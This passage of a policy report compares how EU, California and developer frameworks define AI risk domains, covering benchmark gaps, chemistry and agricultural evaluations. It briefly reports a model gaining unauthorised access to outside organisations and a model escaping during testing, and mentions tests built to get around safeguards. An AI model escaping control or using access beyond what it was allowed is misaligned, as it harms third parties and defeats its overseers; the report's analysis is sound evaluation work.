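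Next, the signatory analyses each candidate. The code lists three essential characteristics, all taken from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it significantly affects the EU market, and its effects can spread at scale. Six other characteristics count towards a risk being systemic, including whether it could materialise faster than people could respond, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage. The signatory also considers possible sources of the risk, using a non-exhaustive list of 14 capabilities, 10 behavioural tendencies ("propensities" in the code) and 13 features of a model or its surroundings. One of those features is the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect, and the code gives the ecological environment as an example.

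The signatory then decides which candidates are systemic risks, and the code gives no scoring rule for this. The signatory assesses each risk it identifies in the same way as the four specified ones, by writing scenarios, testing the model, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If measurable tiers don't suit a risk that the signatory added, the signatory can use other criteria. A risk can therefore be listed before anyone knows how to measure it, which OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category do not allow.

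The code also requires "open-ended testing", intended to reveal unexpected behaviours and abilities. This testing is part of the analysis of risks that the signatory has already identified, and its stated purpose is to understand those risks better. The code doesn't require anyone to start testing without a risk in mind. A tester who explores a model's knowledge of biology under the CBRN heading might well come across something from another field, and the signatory would then have to consider it in the next round of identification.

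### California's definition, and the case of agriculture

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, takes a different approach. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

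- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form. Unlike the EU's list of routes to harm, the law's list is exhaustive. This matters for a field like agriculture, which is not on any of the lists described so far.

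The EU code could cover harm to agriculture in two ways. Its CBRN risk includes biological and chemical attacks without specifying that the victims must be people, so an attack on crops or livestock arguably counts already. A signatory could also list harm to farming as a separate risk, since the examples it must draw on include the environment, non-human welfare and economic security. The signatory could probably show easily that a large agricultural loss affects the EU market. It would be harder to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, and doing so might require tests that nobody has yet run.

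California's SB 53 could cover agriculture only as property, which includes crops and herds. An attack on them with a biological weapon could meet the law's definition if a model gave expert-level help and the single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses. Damage that built up over several seasons would be hard to describe as a single incident. An accident in which a person followed a model's bad advice would probably not qualify, however large the losses, because it involves no weapon, crime or loss of control. The EU code could therefore treat agriculture as a separate field, while SB 53 could cover only certain attacks on it.

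California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also less likely to change. From January 2027, a state department must review three of the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies are covered. Legislators would have to decide to widen "catastrophic risk" without a scheduled review to prompt them. SB 53 is clearer, however. A developer can read the three routes and know what it has to assess, while two signatories of the EU code could follow the same steps in good faith and end up with different lists of risks.

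### What the common benchmarks cover

In August 2025, a month after the code was published, a group based mainly at Sapienza University of Rome compared it with the tests that developers commonly report (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025, *Bench-2-CoP*). The group reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and found 23 benchmarks in regular use. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of difficult questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total. The two largest were MMLU, with 115,700 questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social bias. The other three were CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions).

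The researchers used a language model to sort the questions into 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the code, whose final text lists 14 and 10. One question could count towards several categories. To check the method, experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers compared three models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. It then labelled all 194,955 questions.

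| Category | Questions | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | about 105,000 | MMLU |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 | BBQ |
| Unreliable performance | about 36,000 | MMLU |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | Big Bench Hard, MMLU |
| Ability to control physical systems | 277 | BBQ |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | MMLU |
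| CBRN capabilities | 17 | MMLU |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | none |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | none |
| Automated AI research | 0 | none |

The model also found no questions about whether AI systems collude or conflict with one another. Prandi and colleagues call the results a "benchmark-regulation gap" and conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide the evidence the code requires.

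The exact counts may be wrong. Of the 277 questions classified as being about controlling physical systems, 245 came from a test of social bias, so some of those are probably mistakes. The check against human experts is also weak for rare categories. If only 17 of the questions concern CBRN, a sample of 597 had roughly a 5% chance of including any of them, so the agreement scores are almost no evidence of how well the model recognises such questions. But the broad conclusion would hold despite a large error, because even if the true number were ten times higher, CBRN would account for less than 0.1% of the questions.

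A more important limit is the choice of benchmarks. These mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, and none was designed to find dangerous capabilities. One of the 23 benchmarks in regular use came from SecureBio, and both OpenAI and Anthropic used it, but the researchers left it out of the six. Including it would presumably have raised the CBRN count. They also left out the confidential evaluations that developers run themselves or commission from outside groups, arguing that tests outside the standard public record cannot serve as public evidence of compliance. That is a fair point about accountability, but the figure of 17 is not evidence that developers barely test for CBRN risks. OpenAI's system cards describe biological tests in some detail.

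The study also could not have found a domain missing from the code's list of capabilities and propensities. It measured how well some popular tests cover that list and took its categories from it, so it had no category for questions about farming or ecology.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff the week before those powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

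The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

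By October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*. The Commission's questioning was still in the news on 24 November, when Uuk (2026) covered it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.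 The reported steps so far are requests and warnings, with no fines or recalls.

None of the topics officials have described publicly concerns how a provider drew up its list of risks. The additional questions in August may have covered this, since identifying risks is part of assessing them. But a unit of 36 people with two break-ins to examine is unlikely to spend much time checking whether a company considered an unlisted field carefully enough.

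### Whether the duty leads to new tests

No signatory appears to have published a report that names a systemic risk beyond the required four. OpenAI's governance framework lists only those four. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced an example framework based mainly on the third draft of the code. It lists the same four risks and adds a section on processes for discovering others.

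A signatory may have identified a fifth risk, and run tests in a new domain, without the public knowing. Before releasing a model, it must send the AI Office a full report that describes how it looked for risks and what it found. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory can remove from it commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

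The incentives make this doubtful, though. A company that identifies a fifth risk has to write scenarios for it, find or build tests, estimate the harm and justify releasing the model. If it can't, it may have to delay the release. If the company finds no further risk, it only has to describe how it looked, and the company itself decides whether there is a further risk. Some signatories will search conscientiously anyway. The AI Office can object to a search that looks perfunctory, but it would need some idea of what the company had missed.

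Naming a risk in the code seems to have more effect, since OpenAI listed harmful manipulation for legal purposes after dropping persuasion from its own framework. If the code doesn't name a field, signatories are probably most likely to assess it after a warning from the AI Office or its scientific panel, because they would then have to explain why they had left it out. Someone would first have to bring the field to the regulator's attention.

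## Chemistry: from a drug-discovery experiment to a new benchmark

Chemistry is on almost every public list of dangerous domains, and governments have worried about chemical weapons for more than a century. Yet scientists at one company who used AI to design molecules hadn't thought about misuse until the organisers of an arms-control conference asked them to.

### An unusual invitation

In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina firm that looks for drugs for rare and communicable diseases, received a request to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the talk was to cover how someone might misuse AI software for drug development. The conference, Spiez CONVERGENCE, takes place in Switzerland every two years. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms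 control perspective* explains that the Swiss started it in 2014 to monitor whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

The company's scientists had not asked themselves this question before. They later wrote, "The thought had never previously struck us," according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They had spent decades using computers to improve people's health. Nobody had trained them to think about misuse, and machine-learning research didn't require it.

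As a demonstration, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, set the company's drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. Within hours it had generated many molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and others were apparently new, but the researchers made none of them.

Urbina told Scientific American that it felt "a little surreal" because the work was so similar to what the company did every day. Both scientists wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to refine the results or test any of the substances. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University who was not involved, thought they were right to stop once they could show that the threat existed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the two scientists published the result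 as a warning and withheld operational detail, which limited the information hazard (the risk of spreading true information).

The company had help from weapons specialists. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, co-wrote the paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss defence department, co-wrote a follow-up that July, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

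They recommended that scientists discuss misuse at major conferences, that applicants for research funding describe the broader effects of their work, and that universities teach students about misuse early, especially students of computing. They also proposed a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities, and an online interface through which a company could offer its models while limiting what users do with them. Hendrix, in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, adds an industry code of conduct to the list. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) introduces an August podcast in which Ekins and Lentzos discussed why governments should take a more active part in regulating such software.

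The recommendations, as reported at the time, did not include testing new models for dangerous capabilities. Today's testing rules probably would not have covered the company's software anyway, because they apply to large general-purpose models. California's SB 53, for example, covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing, while Ekins and Urbina ran their program on an ordinary personal computer.

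The scientists had the necessary software and chemical knowledge for some time, but the finding also depended on a question from the conference organisers. Once the scientists had that question, the work was quick. The organisers were already looking at chemical weapons, so the work exposed an overlooked route to a familiar harm. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how anyone would notice a harm in a field that no arms-control body watches.

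### How far a design is from a weapon

Some specialists thought the experiment proved less than the headlines suggested. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what is possible in theory may not be possible in practice. A person with a design still has to make the substance and use it, and the experiment tested neither step. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore thought new regulation might be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that software able to generate so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

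The narrower reading in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* fits the evidence best. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program towards a harmful goal. It did not show that the particular molecules were toxic, since the software only predicted their toxicity and nobody synthesised or tested them.

The experiment did not measure uplift either, because Ekins and Urbina had no comparison group of chemists working without the software. Chemists already knew about the established weapons in the output, and nobody knows whether the new molecules would have worked. CSIS describes what an actor needs as a ladder, and the software might add one rung, whose value would depend on the actor. These are good reasons not to treat the paper as proof of imminent danger, but they don't weaken its other message, that competent people had used a dual-use tool for years without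 considering its harmful use.

### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

By 2025 OpenAI had an explicit policy on chemical threats, which it grouped with biological threats in one Tracked Category. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI wrote that it would build safeguards against both but would prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators of whether a model had reached High or Critical for the whole category. It cited "the higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones".

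Even critics of the joint category accept the point about severity. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a 2026 essay by a recent chemistry PhD graduate, acknowledges that a pathogen can multiply and spread after release. Chemicals generally can't, so the amount people produce and release limits the harm.

Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it isn't evidence that a biological test measures chemical ability. To rely on biological tests for both, OpenAI must also assume that they will give warning before a model becomes dangerous in chemistry. Suppose a school uses French exam marks to place pupils in Spanish classes. Most placements will be reasonable, because pupils who are good at one language are often good at the other. But a pupil who grew up speaking Spanish and knows no French will be placed with the beginners, and the school won't discover the mistake from its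 French exam.

The assumption is plausible. The essay describes many laboratory techniques that chemists and biologists share, and classes of substance, such as toxins and pharmaceuticals, that belong to both fields. Looking up safety information is much the same task in either. Both fields also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical sense that experimenters gain from experience and struggle to write down. A model that could supply some of this knowledge in a biology laboratory might well do the same in a chemistry laboratory.

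The author worries about the abilities the two fields don't share. A chemical risk can depend on the combination of substance, process, scale and intended use, and changing any one of them can alter the risk radically. If mostly biologists write the tests, the datasets may be mostly about pathogens, and "chemical safety" may come to mean only the part of chemistry that matters to biology. This is an informed suspicion, since the essay contains no test results and its author had been reading about the subject for only a couple of months. But OpenAI does not appear to have published measurements that support its side either, such as how closely its models' biological and chemical abilities rise together.

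This imbalance is older than OpenAI's framework. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that for two decades the vast majority of attention to dual-use risk has gone to biology and powerful AI, even though governments have long restricted the manufacture and possession of certain chemicals.

The wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold also favours biology, although the High threshold mentions biological and chemical threats equally. A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, with a biological agent given as the example, or it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. A new chemical threat could perhaps satisfy the first condition but not the second. OpenAI also does not say whether chemistry would pass its five criteria on its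 own, and the footnote about severity makes this a reasonable question.

In practice, the risk that the proxy misses a model's chemical ability has become less important at the High threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records the decision to treat ChatGPT agent, a model launched in July 2025 that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in the joint category. The newest models are rated High as well. That rating requires safeguards against both chemical and biological misuse, even if nobody has established how good the model is at chemistry. If a biological test overstates a model's chemical ability, the safeguards may block legitimate chemists' requests, but the error is on the side of caution. The proxy still matters for the Critical threshold, where a missed warning could mean that development continues without the required protections.

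The company does consider chemical threats. Its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 has a section headed "Biological and Chemical Threat Modeling", although the headings for the tests that decide a rating refer only to biology. Turner describes several tests from the same document, including predicting which biological hypotheses an experiment will support and a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. The closest to chemistry is a set of tasks on molecular properties in EUREKA-Bench, the test of inventiveness in computational biology. Turner set out to read about biology, so this selection may leave out relevant tests.

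OpenAI does test its models' chemistry to measure how useful they are. Three days after the GPT-6.2 card, it released MedChemBench, a benchmark for medicinal chemistry, the design of drug molecules. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* explains that the benchmark tests how well models read molecular structures, interpret experimental results and choose which compounds to test next. The company presents it as a measure of how well models can help with early drug discovery, not as part of a risk assessment.

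### Testing chemistry separately

Some developers do report chemistry under its own heading. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a model called Beam used WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Each question has four possible answers, labelled A to D. The evaluators don't ask the model to write a reply. They look at the probability it gives to each label and count the most probable one as its answer:

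predicted answer to question i = the label c that maximises log p(c | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the text of the question with its four options, and p is the probability the model assigns. The final score is the percentage of predicted answers that match the reference answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat. Another advantage for measuring knowledge is that a model can't refuse to answer, because the evaluators read its preference among four letters. For the same reason, the score provides no evidence about safeguards, and the Beam developers acknowledge that the benchmark does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation. For biological weapons, they had evidence on knowledge, agent tasks, refusals and human uplift, but their chemistry assessment measures only knowledge, with a multiple-choice test.

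ChemSafetyBench (2024) is a broader public benchmark, with more than 30,000 items on the properties of chemicals, the legality of their use and how to synthesise them, including some designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) cites it in arguing that chemistry needs its own safety tests, because a general score for chatbot safety provides too little information.

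Others rely on general chemistry exams. TakeOverBench's *Chemical weapons development*, a page in a public tracker of AI risks, uses ChemBench, which has more than 2,700 questions on subjects such as analytical and organic chemistry. The tracker's top score was 66%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, and nobody had updated the entry for 13 months. Making a chemical weapon presumably requires knowledge of organic chemistry, but most people with that knowledge are students and working chemists, so a high score does not distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only useful for teaching chemistry.

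### DualChem

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluation services to AI developers and governments, announced a benchmark intended for that problem. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, describes it as the first product of a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with the US government's AI testing centre. Sehwag calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently a newer name for CAISI.

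DualChem contains questions that a graduate student and a person with bad intentions might ask in the same words, whereas most earlier safety benchmarks contain plainly harmful requests. Scale wanted to find out whether models help with DualChem's questions, whether they detect the possible danger, and where their safeguards fall short. Sehwag adds that any attempt to close the gaps has to be weighed against the beneficial work it could block.

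CAISSI and other US government specialists informed the benchmark's scope and its taxonomy, which sorts the questions into types. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, then wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Barnett and Thiergart had raised the problem that governments know things about weapons that outside evaluators don't. Involving government specialists addresses this by bringing the government's concerns into the test without requiring it to publish its reasons for them.

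Scale tested more than 30 frontier models on the benchmark, checking whether their answers were correct, whether they recognised a question as dual-use, and whether they answered or refused. It also asked the models to rate the severity of the risk in a scenario and compared their ratings with experts' judgements. Sehwag reports the results for the models as a group and does not explain how graders judged answers correct, which makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret on their own.

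| Who answered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models, on average | 50% |
| Best models | 67% |
| People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, without a model | 32% |
| People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry, with a model | 48% |

For the human participants, the difference is 16 percentage points and the uplift ratio is 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold gain as an example of a worrying effect, but a gain that large was impossible here because the starting score was 32%. The participants are a relevant group because OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with a basic technical background in the subject.

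People who had a model scored about as well as the average model did by itself, and far below the best model. They may have copied its answers, or overruled it when it was right, but it is hard to tell which because Sehwag's announcement doesn't name the model they used. It doesn't give the number of participants either, so readers can't work out how much of the 16-point improvement could be due to chance. Sehwag calls the improvement a "meaningful capability gap with potential real-world implications". It is evidence that models help people answer hard chemistry questions, but a trial would have to include practical work to show that they help people carry out chemistry.

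Models often identified that a question could be dual-use but usually gave a substantive answer anyway. Across the models, identifying a risk was only weakly linked to refusing. Their severity ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' and varied a lot from case to case.

Sehwag treats the first of these findings as a failure of safeguards, but a model that answers a student's ordinary question after noting that somebody could misuse the information may be behaving sensibly. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the text often contains no sign of what the person intends. A model that refused all 600 would look very safe but be of little use to a chemist. The weak agreement on severity is more troubling, because a model that can't tell a slightly sensitive question from a very sensitive one has no good basis for deciding which to answer.

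If the wording of a question doesn't reveal who is asking, some of the protection has to come from outside the model. Sehwag concludes that safety mechanisms based on refusal may not be enough. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* reaches a similar conclusion about automated laboratories. It recommends separating what a model can do from what it is allowed to do, through identity checks, restrictions on equipment and materials, and an independent emergency stop. This resembles the controlled access that Ekins, Urbina and their co-authors proposed in 2022. OpenAI has adopted something similar for its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, whose safeguards include a section on "trust-based access".

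DualChem provides chemistry results that do not depend on biology. It is too early to say whether developers will use the benchmark. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card less than three weeks after Scale's announcement, which was hardly enough time to adopt a new test.

### Laboratory and industrial chemistry

Most chemistry by volume takes place in factories. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that sells chemical information, sorts the uses of AI in chemical organisations into three groups: managing knowledge; discovering and designing molecules; and development, scale-up and deployment. The third includes manufacturing, supply chains, safety validation and quality control. Laboratory chemistry belongs mainly to the second group, and industrial chemistry to the third.

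Public evaluations are almost entirely about the laboratory. OpenAI's definition of its biological and chemical category refers to research, development and skill-building, including "assistance with laboratory work". The published descriptions of the chemistry benchmarks are similar:

| Benchmark | Subjects named in the description | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Chem | Hazardous chemical knowledge | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
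| ChemSafetyBench | Properties, legality of use, synthesis | *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* |
| ChemBench | General chemistry, including analytical and organic | TakeOverBench |
| MedChemBench | Molecular structures, experimental results, choice of compounds | OpenAI |
| DualChem | Molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation, information management | Sehwag |

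None of these descriptions mentions chemical plants, industrial processes or supply chains. Some individual questions may touch on them, and developers or governments may have private tests that do. The public record doesn't show whether developers considered industrial chemistry and decided that it did not belong in an evaluation of severe risks, or never considered it.

*It's time we took chem out of chem bio* gives the difference in scale as a main reason for treating chemistry separately from biology. It adds that the history of chemical harm includes industrial disasters, workplace exposure and environmental contamination as well as weapons. Many of those harms were accidents, which fit poorly into most dangerous-capability evaluations because these assume that somebody intends harm. The EU's code covers accidents, but no signatory appears to have published an evaluation of industrial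 chemistry.

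## Agriculture and animal behaviour: published concerns and missing tests

None of the frameworks described so far lists agriculture or animal behaviour as a separate domain, whereas industrial chemistry at least belongs to a field that developers list. Researchers do test AI models in both areas, but mostly to measure how useful the models are to farmers or biologists. No developer or government appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation for either one.

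### How researchers test farm advice

Farmers already ask chatbots about pests, fertiliser and prices. De Clercq, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can help boost food production*, cite a study in which language models correctly answered 93% of the questions on a certification exam for US crop advisers. But *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) lists pesticide misuse, delayed disease control, economic loss and unsafe food among the possible results of a fluent but wrong answer.

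Most agricultural benchmarks measure accuracy. *AgriGPT* (2025), a paper presenting an AI model for farming, introduced AgriBench-13K, which has 12,780 items in 13 types of task, such as classifying or extracting information. The benchmark tests general competence across agriculture.

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) focuses more on safety. It presents a benchmark of 85,979 items in Bengali, built from 284 government publications. One part asks models for advice on treating crops and compares the chemicals and doses in their answers with those in the source. Even when the models had the correct evidence, 4% to 7% of their answers contained chemical advice that the evidence did not support. Another part has 3,216 unsafe or inappropriate requests that the model should refuse, and 16,896 items on which it should ask for a missing detail, such as which crop the farmer is growing.

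Reza and colleagues also trained a model further (fine-tuned it) on their own farming examples. It became much better at general farming questions but refused fewer of the unsafe ones. They call this analysis exploratory. If the result holds up, it suggests that a company could weaken a model's safeguards just by making the model more expert in a subject, whether farming or another.

Digital Green, an organisation that builds advice tools for small farmers, tried to make its AI both knowledgeable and cautious. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation trained one model to recall expert-checked facts and added a separate layer to turn them into suitable advice. That layer improved the safety scores.

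An accurate answer doesn't help a farmer who can't understand it or doesn't trust it. Kpodo (2026) makes this point in *Beyond the model*, an article for CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres. The article draws on a November 2025 meeting of people who build and study AI tools for farmers. Kpodo wants evaluators to examine the model, the system around it and how people run it, and to measure which farmers benefit and which are left out.

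All these evaluations mainly concern people who want a good harvest. They test for accidental harm, in which the model gives bad advice and the farmer follows it. An uplift trial instead tests whether a model's help is good enough to make a harmful task easier. A high score on farm advice, like a high score on a general chemistry exam, isn't enough to determine this.

### Two free chatbots and nine pests

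The most detailed study of the information general-purpose models can provide about protecting crops comes from an entomologist, with funding from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025) examines whether farmers could learn about alternatives to chemical pesticides from free chatbots. Much of the evidence on these alternatives is behind paywalls or written in jargon, and some farmers get their advice from companies that sell pesticides.

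In June and July 2025, Wyckhuys asked the free versions of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 the same detailed questions about three insect pests, three plant diseases and three types of weed. DeepSeek could search the web, while Wyckhuys treated ChatGPT as relying on its training data. For each pest, disease or weed, the chatbot had to review the scientific literature and report how well non-chemical methods worked in laboratories, greenhouses and fields. The methods included natural predators, plant extracts and changes in how farmers grow the crop.

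Wyckhuys compared the two chatbots fully only on the insects. The table gives averages per type of method.

| Insect pest | Solutions reported (DeepSeek / ChatGPT) | Publications reportedly consulted (DeepSeek / ChatGPT) | Maximum effectiveness in the field (DeepSeek / ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverleaf whitefly | 13.8 / 5.8 | 774 / 17 | No significant difference |
| Cotton bollworm | 14.8 / 9.0 | 2,669 / 551 | 82% / 63% |
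| Diamondback moth | 11.0 / 6.2 | 1,939 / 39 | 81% / 57% |

DeepSeek looks far better here, but the chatbots reported the publication counts themselves, and Wyckhuys warns that hallucination could explain DeepSeek's enormous numbers. The comparison may also have favoured DeepSeek because Wyckhuys wrote the instructions for both chatbots by asking DeepSeek how it would carry out a literature review and revising its answer.

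Wyckhuys also counts DeepSeek's consistency in its favour. DeepSeek's laboratory figures explained 84% of the variation in its average field figures, compared with 22% for ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model would be just as consistent if it made up each laboratory figure and subtracted about a fifth to get the field figure. When Wyckhuys compared the two chatbots' field figures for the same methods, one set explained only about 3% of the variation in the other, so at least one chatbot must often have been wrong.

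Some errors were easy for a specialist to spot. DeepSeek's output included a laboratory result in which planting hedgerows reduced a pest by 85% to 87%, but hedgerows can't be planted in a laboratory. It also made up a natural enemy of the whitefly and gave references for it. ChatGPT left out all predators of the diamondback moth. Both chatbots got the broad trends right, and several of their figures matched published results. Wyckhuys concludes that they could support decisions on farms if experts check their output. Both models are now well behind the best available, so their error rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models.

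The study had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift of any kind, including whether a chatbot helped people make better decisions. It does describe an AI adviser that farmers in Kenya were already using. The adviser raised yields by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 for about $1.50 a season, but it also recommended insecticide practices that differ notably from global best practice. An evaluation that measured only yields would have missed the problem with the insecticide advice.

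### Concerns about deliberate harm

In October 2024, De Clercq and colleagues reviewed the risks of language models in farming. They list lost jobs, companies collecting farmers' data, biased advice that suits rich countries better than poor ones, misinformation, farmers who stop thinking for themselves, and legal disputes over inventions. Most of these would build up gradually through ordinary use.

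De Clercq and colleagues discuss deliberate harm briefly, under misinformation. They suggest that someone might trick a model into explaining how to sabotage a farm, or plant false information in its training data. They add that bad advice could have "catastrophic outcomes" if it spread widely, whether by accident or through an attack. They compare this to Sri Lanka, where a sudden government ban on chemical fertilisers led to a sharp fall in harvests. No language model was involved in that decision, and the researchers did not test whether a model could help anyone cause something similar. They argue that policymakers should pay attention, which is a reasonable request on this evidence.

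The agricultural work described above, most of it later, dealt with wrong advice rather than sabotage. Biosecurity researchers have come closer to calling for tests of deliberate harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to concentrate on abilities that could lead to human pandemics, or to "similar pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment". Crops and livestock are therefore within the scope of the tests they propose. But they rank abilities using a US policy whose top category concerns threats to public health, so an evaluator could follow their advice and still test only for human disease.

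Pannu and colleagues also object to building tests around lists of known pathogens, arguing that such lists can create a false sense of security and make people less watchful for new risks. Lists of domains can probably do the same.

Specialists in agricultural security have said for years that their field is neglected, mostly without mentioning AI. *The urgent need for biosecurity education within the agribusiness sector* calls the subject "often-neglected and forgotten", and *From fiction to reality*, an article in the World Organisation for Animal Health's magazine, The Animal Echo, calls deliberate attacks on livestock under-recognised. Young (2025), in *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*, told a US House subcommittee that no single vetted source covers the range of threats to food, agriculture and water.

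At the same hearing, Asha George of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense said that the US Department of Agriculture spent $700 million on biodefence in the 2022 fiscal year, while the Department of Health and Human Services spent $8.4 billion. She also said that the national stockpile of veterinary supplies received $6.5 million in 2025, while the main medical stockpile received $980 million. Anyone who wants to build an agricultural test therefore has much less money to draw on than for human health, and presumably fewer specialists. The gap doesn't prove that the agricultural budget is too small, because spending more on human health is easy to justify.

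### The dispute over Insect Allies

Scientists were arguing about the misuse of farm research well before chatbots gave farming advice. An Australian mousepox study that became a standard dual-use case began as pest-control research. A more recent dispute concerned Insect Allies, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced in 2016. DARPA awarded $27 million to teams that would try to use insects to give protective traits to crops already growing in the field. It hoped this would let people respond within one season to drought, disease or a deliberate attack.

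In 2017, the review *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* noted that others could plausibly use the technology to cause harm. Todd Kuiken of North Carolina State University raised similar concerns that year. The wider argument began in October 2018, when a group of European biologists and lawyers criticised the programme in *Science*.

Derek Caetano-Anollés, one of the critics, told Olena in *Questions Raised About DARPA-Funded Crop Program* that they mainly worried about how the programme would look to other countries, which might start their own. The critics did not accuse DARPA of making a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, so the critics examined DARPA's justification. They found no compelling reason to use insects, and pointed out that most countries would have to change their rules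 before farmers could use the technology. The Max Planck Society's *A step towards biological warfare with insects?* (2018) reports that they also thought the system would be easier to develop as a weapon than as a farming tool.

The programme's critics asked US lawmakers to curb its funding and suggested that DARPA restrict what its teams published. Defense One's *Scientists* (2018) quotes their fear that the results could serve as "preliminary instruction manuals". They also complained that there was hardly any public debate about the programme. Restricting publication is compatible with public debate, since people can debate whether research should go ahead without seeing its detailed results, but the critics still had to draw attention to a possible weapon to warn about it.

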